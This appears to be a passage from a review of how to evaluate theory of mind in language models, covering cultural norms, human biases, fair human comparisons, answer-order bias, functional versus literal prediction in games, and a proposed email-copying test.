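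Norms also differ between cultures and workplaces. In some offices, announcing Ben's decision for him would be rude, and a considerate Ana would keep quiet. Translating a test doesn't account for these differences. HopToM can use identical chains of belief in its Chinese and English versions because its questions depend on who learned what. A question about what Ana would do, however, has to state the local norm or specify a group of people, and the answers should then come from that group.

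People's mistakes raise a similar problem. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, note that cognitive scientists study biases to learn how the mind works, while engineers treat them as faults to correct. They think human biases may help people trust each other and predict each other with little effort. Suppose most people in Ben's position forget that Ana can't see the hidden copy. A formal model would predict that Ben thinks Ana thinks Carla expects Room 1, but an assistant predicting real people in his position should expect many of them to think otherwise. Testers can't count both answers as correct in a single score, so they should report agreement with the formal model separately from agreement with people.

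### Comparing models with people fairly

Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. A fair comparison requires people and models to work under the same conditions, so researchers should leave the story on the screen, let people take notes if the models can write out their reasoning, and score each person individually instead of by majority vote.

The answer format should also match, because Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on HopToM when it was given a list of options. When there are options, their order should vary, since Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B both favored option A even though the right answers were spread evenly across the positions.

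### Making the model act on its answer

A model may correctly predict what others will do and not use the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call predicting others' behavior "literal" theory of mind and adapting to it "functional" theory of mind. They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a program that always made the same move. They measured regret, or how many points per round a player falls short of the best possible reply. A win earns 1 point and a loss loses 1, so random play has a regret of 1. Llama 2 70B Chat predicted 92.1% of its opponent's moves, but its regret was 0.86. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.12. The model is old, but the method also suits newer ones because the best reply to a programmed partner is known.

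In a more recent result, from the word game, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched on the expected word nearly every time, whether both players knew both professions or only one did. When only one player knew both, most of the other 13 models matched on it in only about 20% to 30% of games, usually because the better-informed player didn't allow for what the other didn't know. However, the choice of expected word depends on an argument about what sensible players would do. Two players who both pick player 1's word also win the game, but Rocca and colleagues don't count this as a success.

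For the moved meeting, the model could write Ben's email to Ana, who is played by a program, and decide whether to copy Carla openly or secretly. In one version, Ben wants Carla to know about the room and wants to spare Ana a needless note, so the model should copy Carla openly. In the other, Ben wants Carla to know but also wants to find out whether Ana warns her colleagues. The model should then hide the copy, because Ben could learn nothing from Ana's silence if she could see that Carla had been copied.

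To choose correctly, the model must work out what Ana would think about Carla in each case and what she would do as a result. A model that always copies people openly gets only one of the two decisions right, so it gets no credit if both are required. A model might reasonably object to testing a colleague in secret, so the researchers should record refusals separately instead of marking them wrong.
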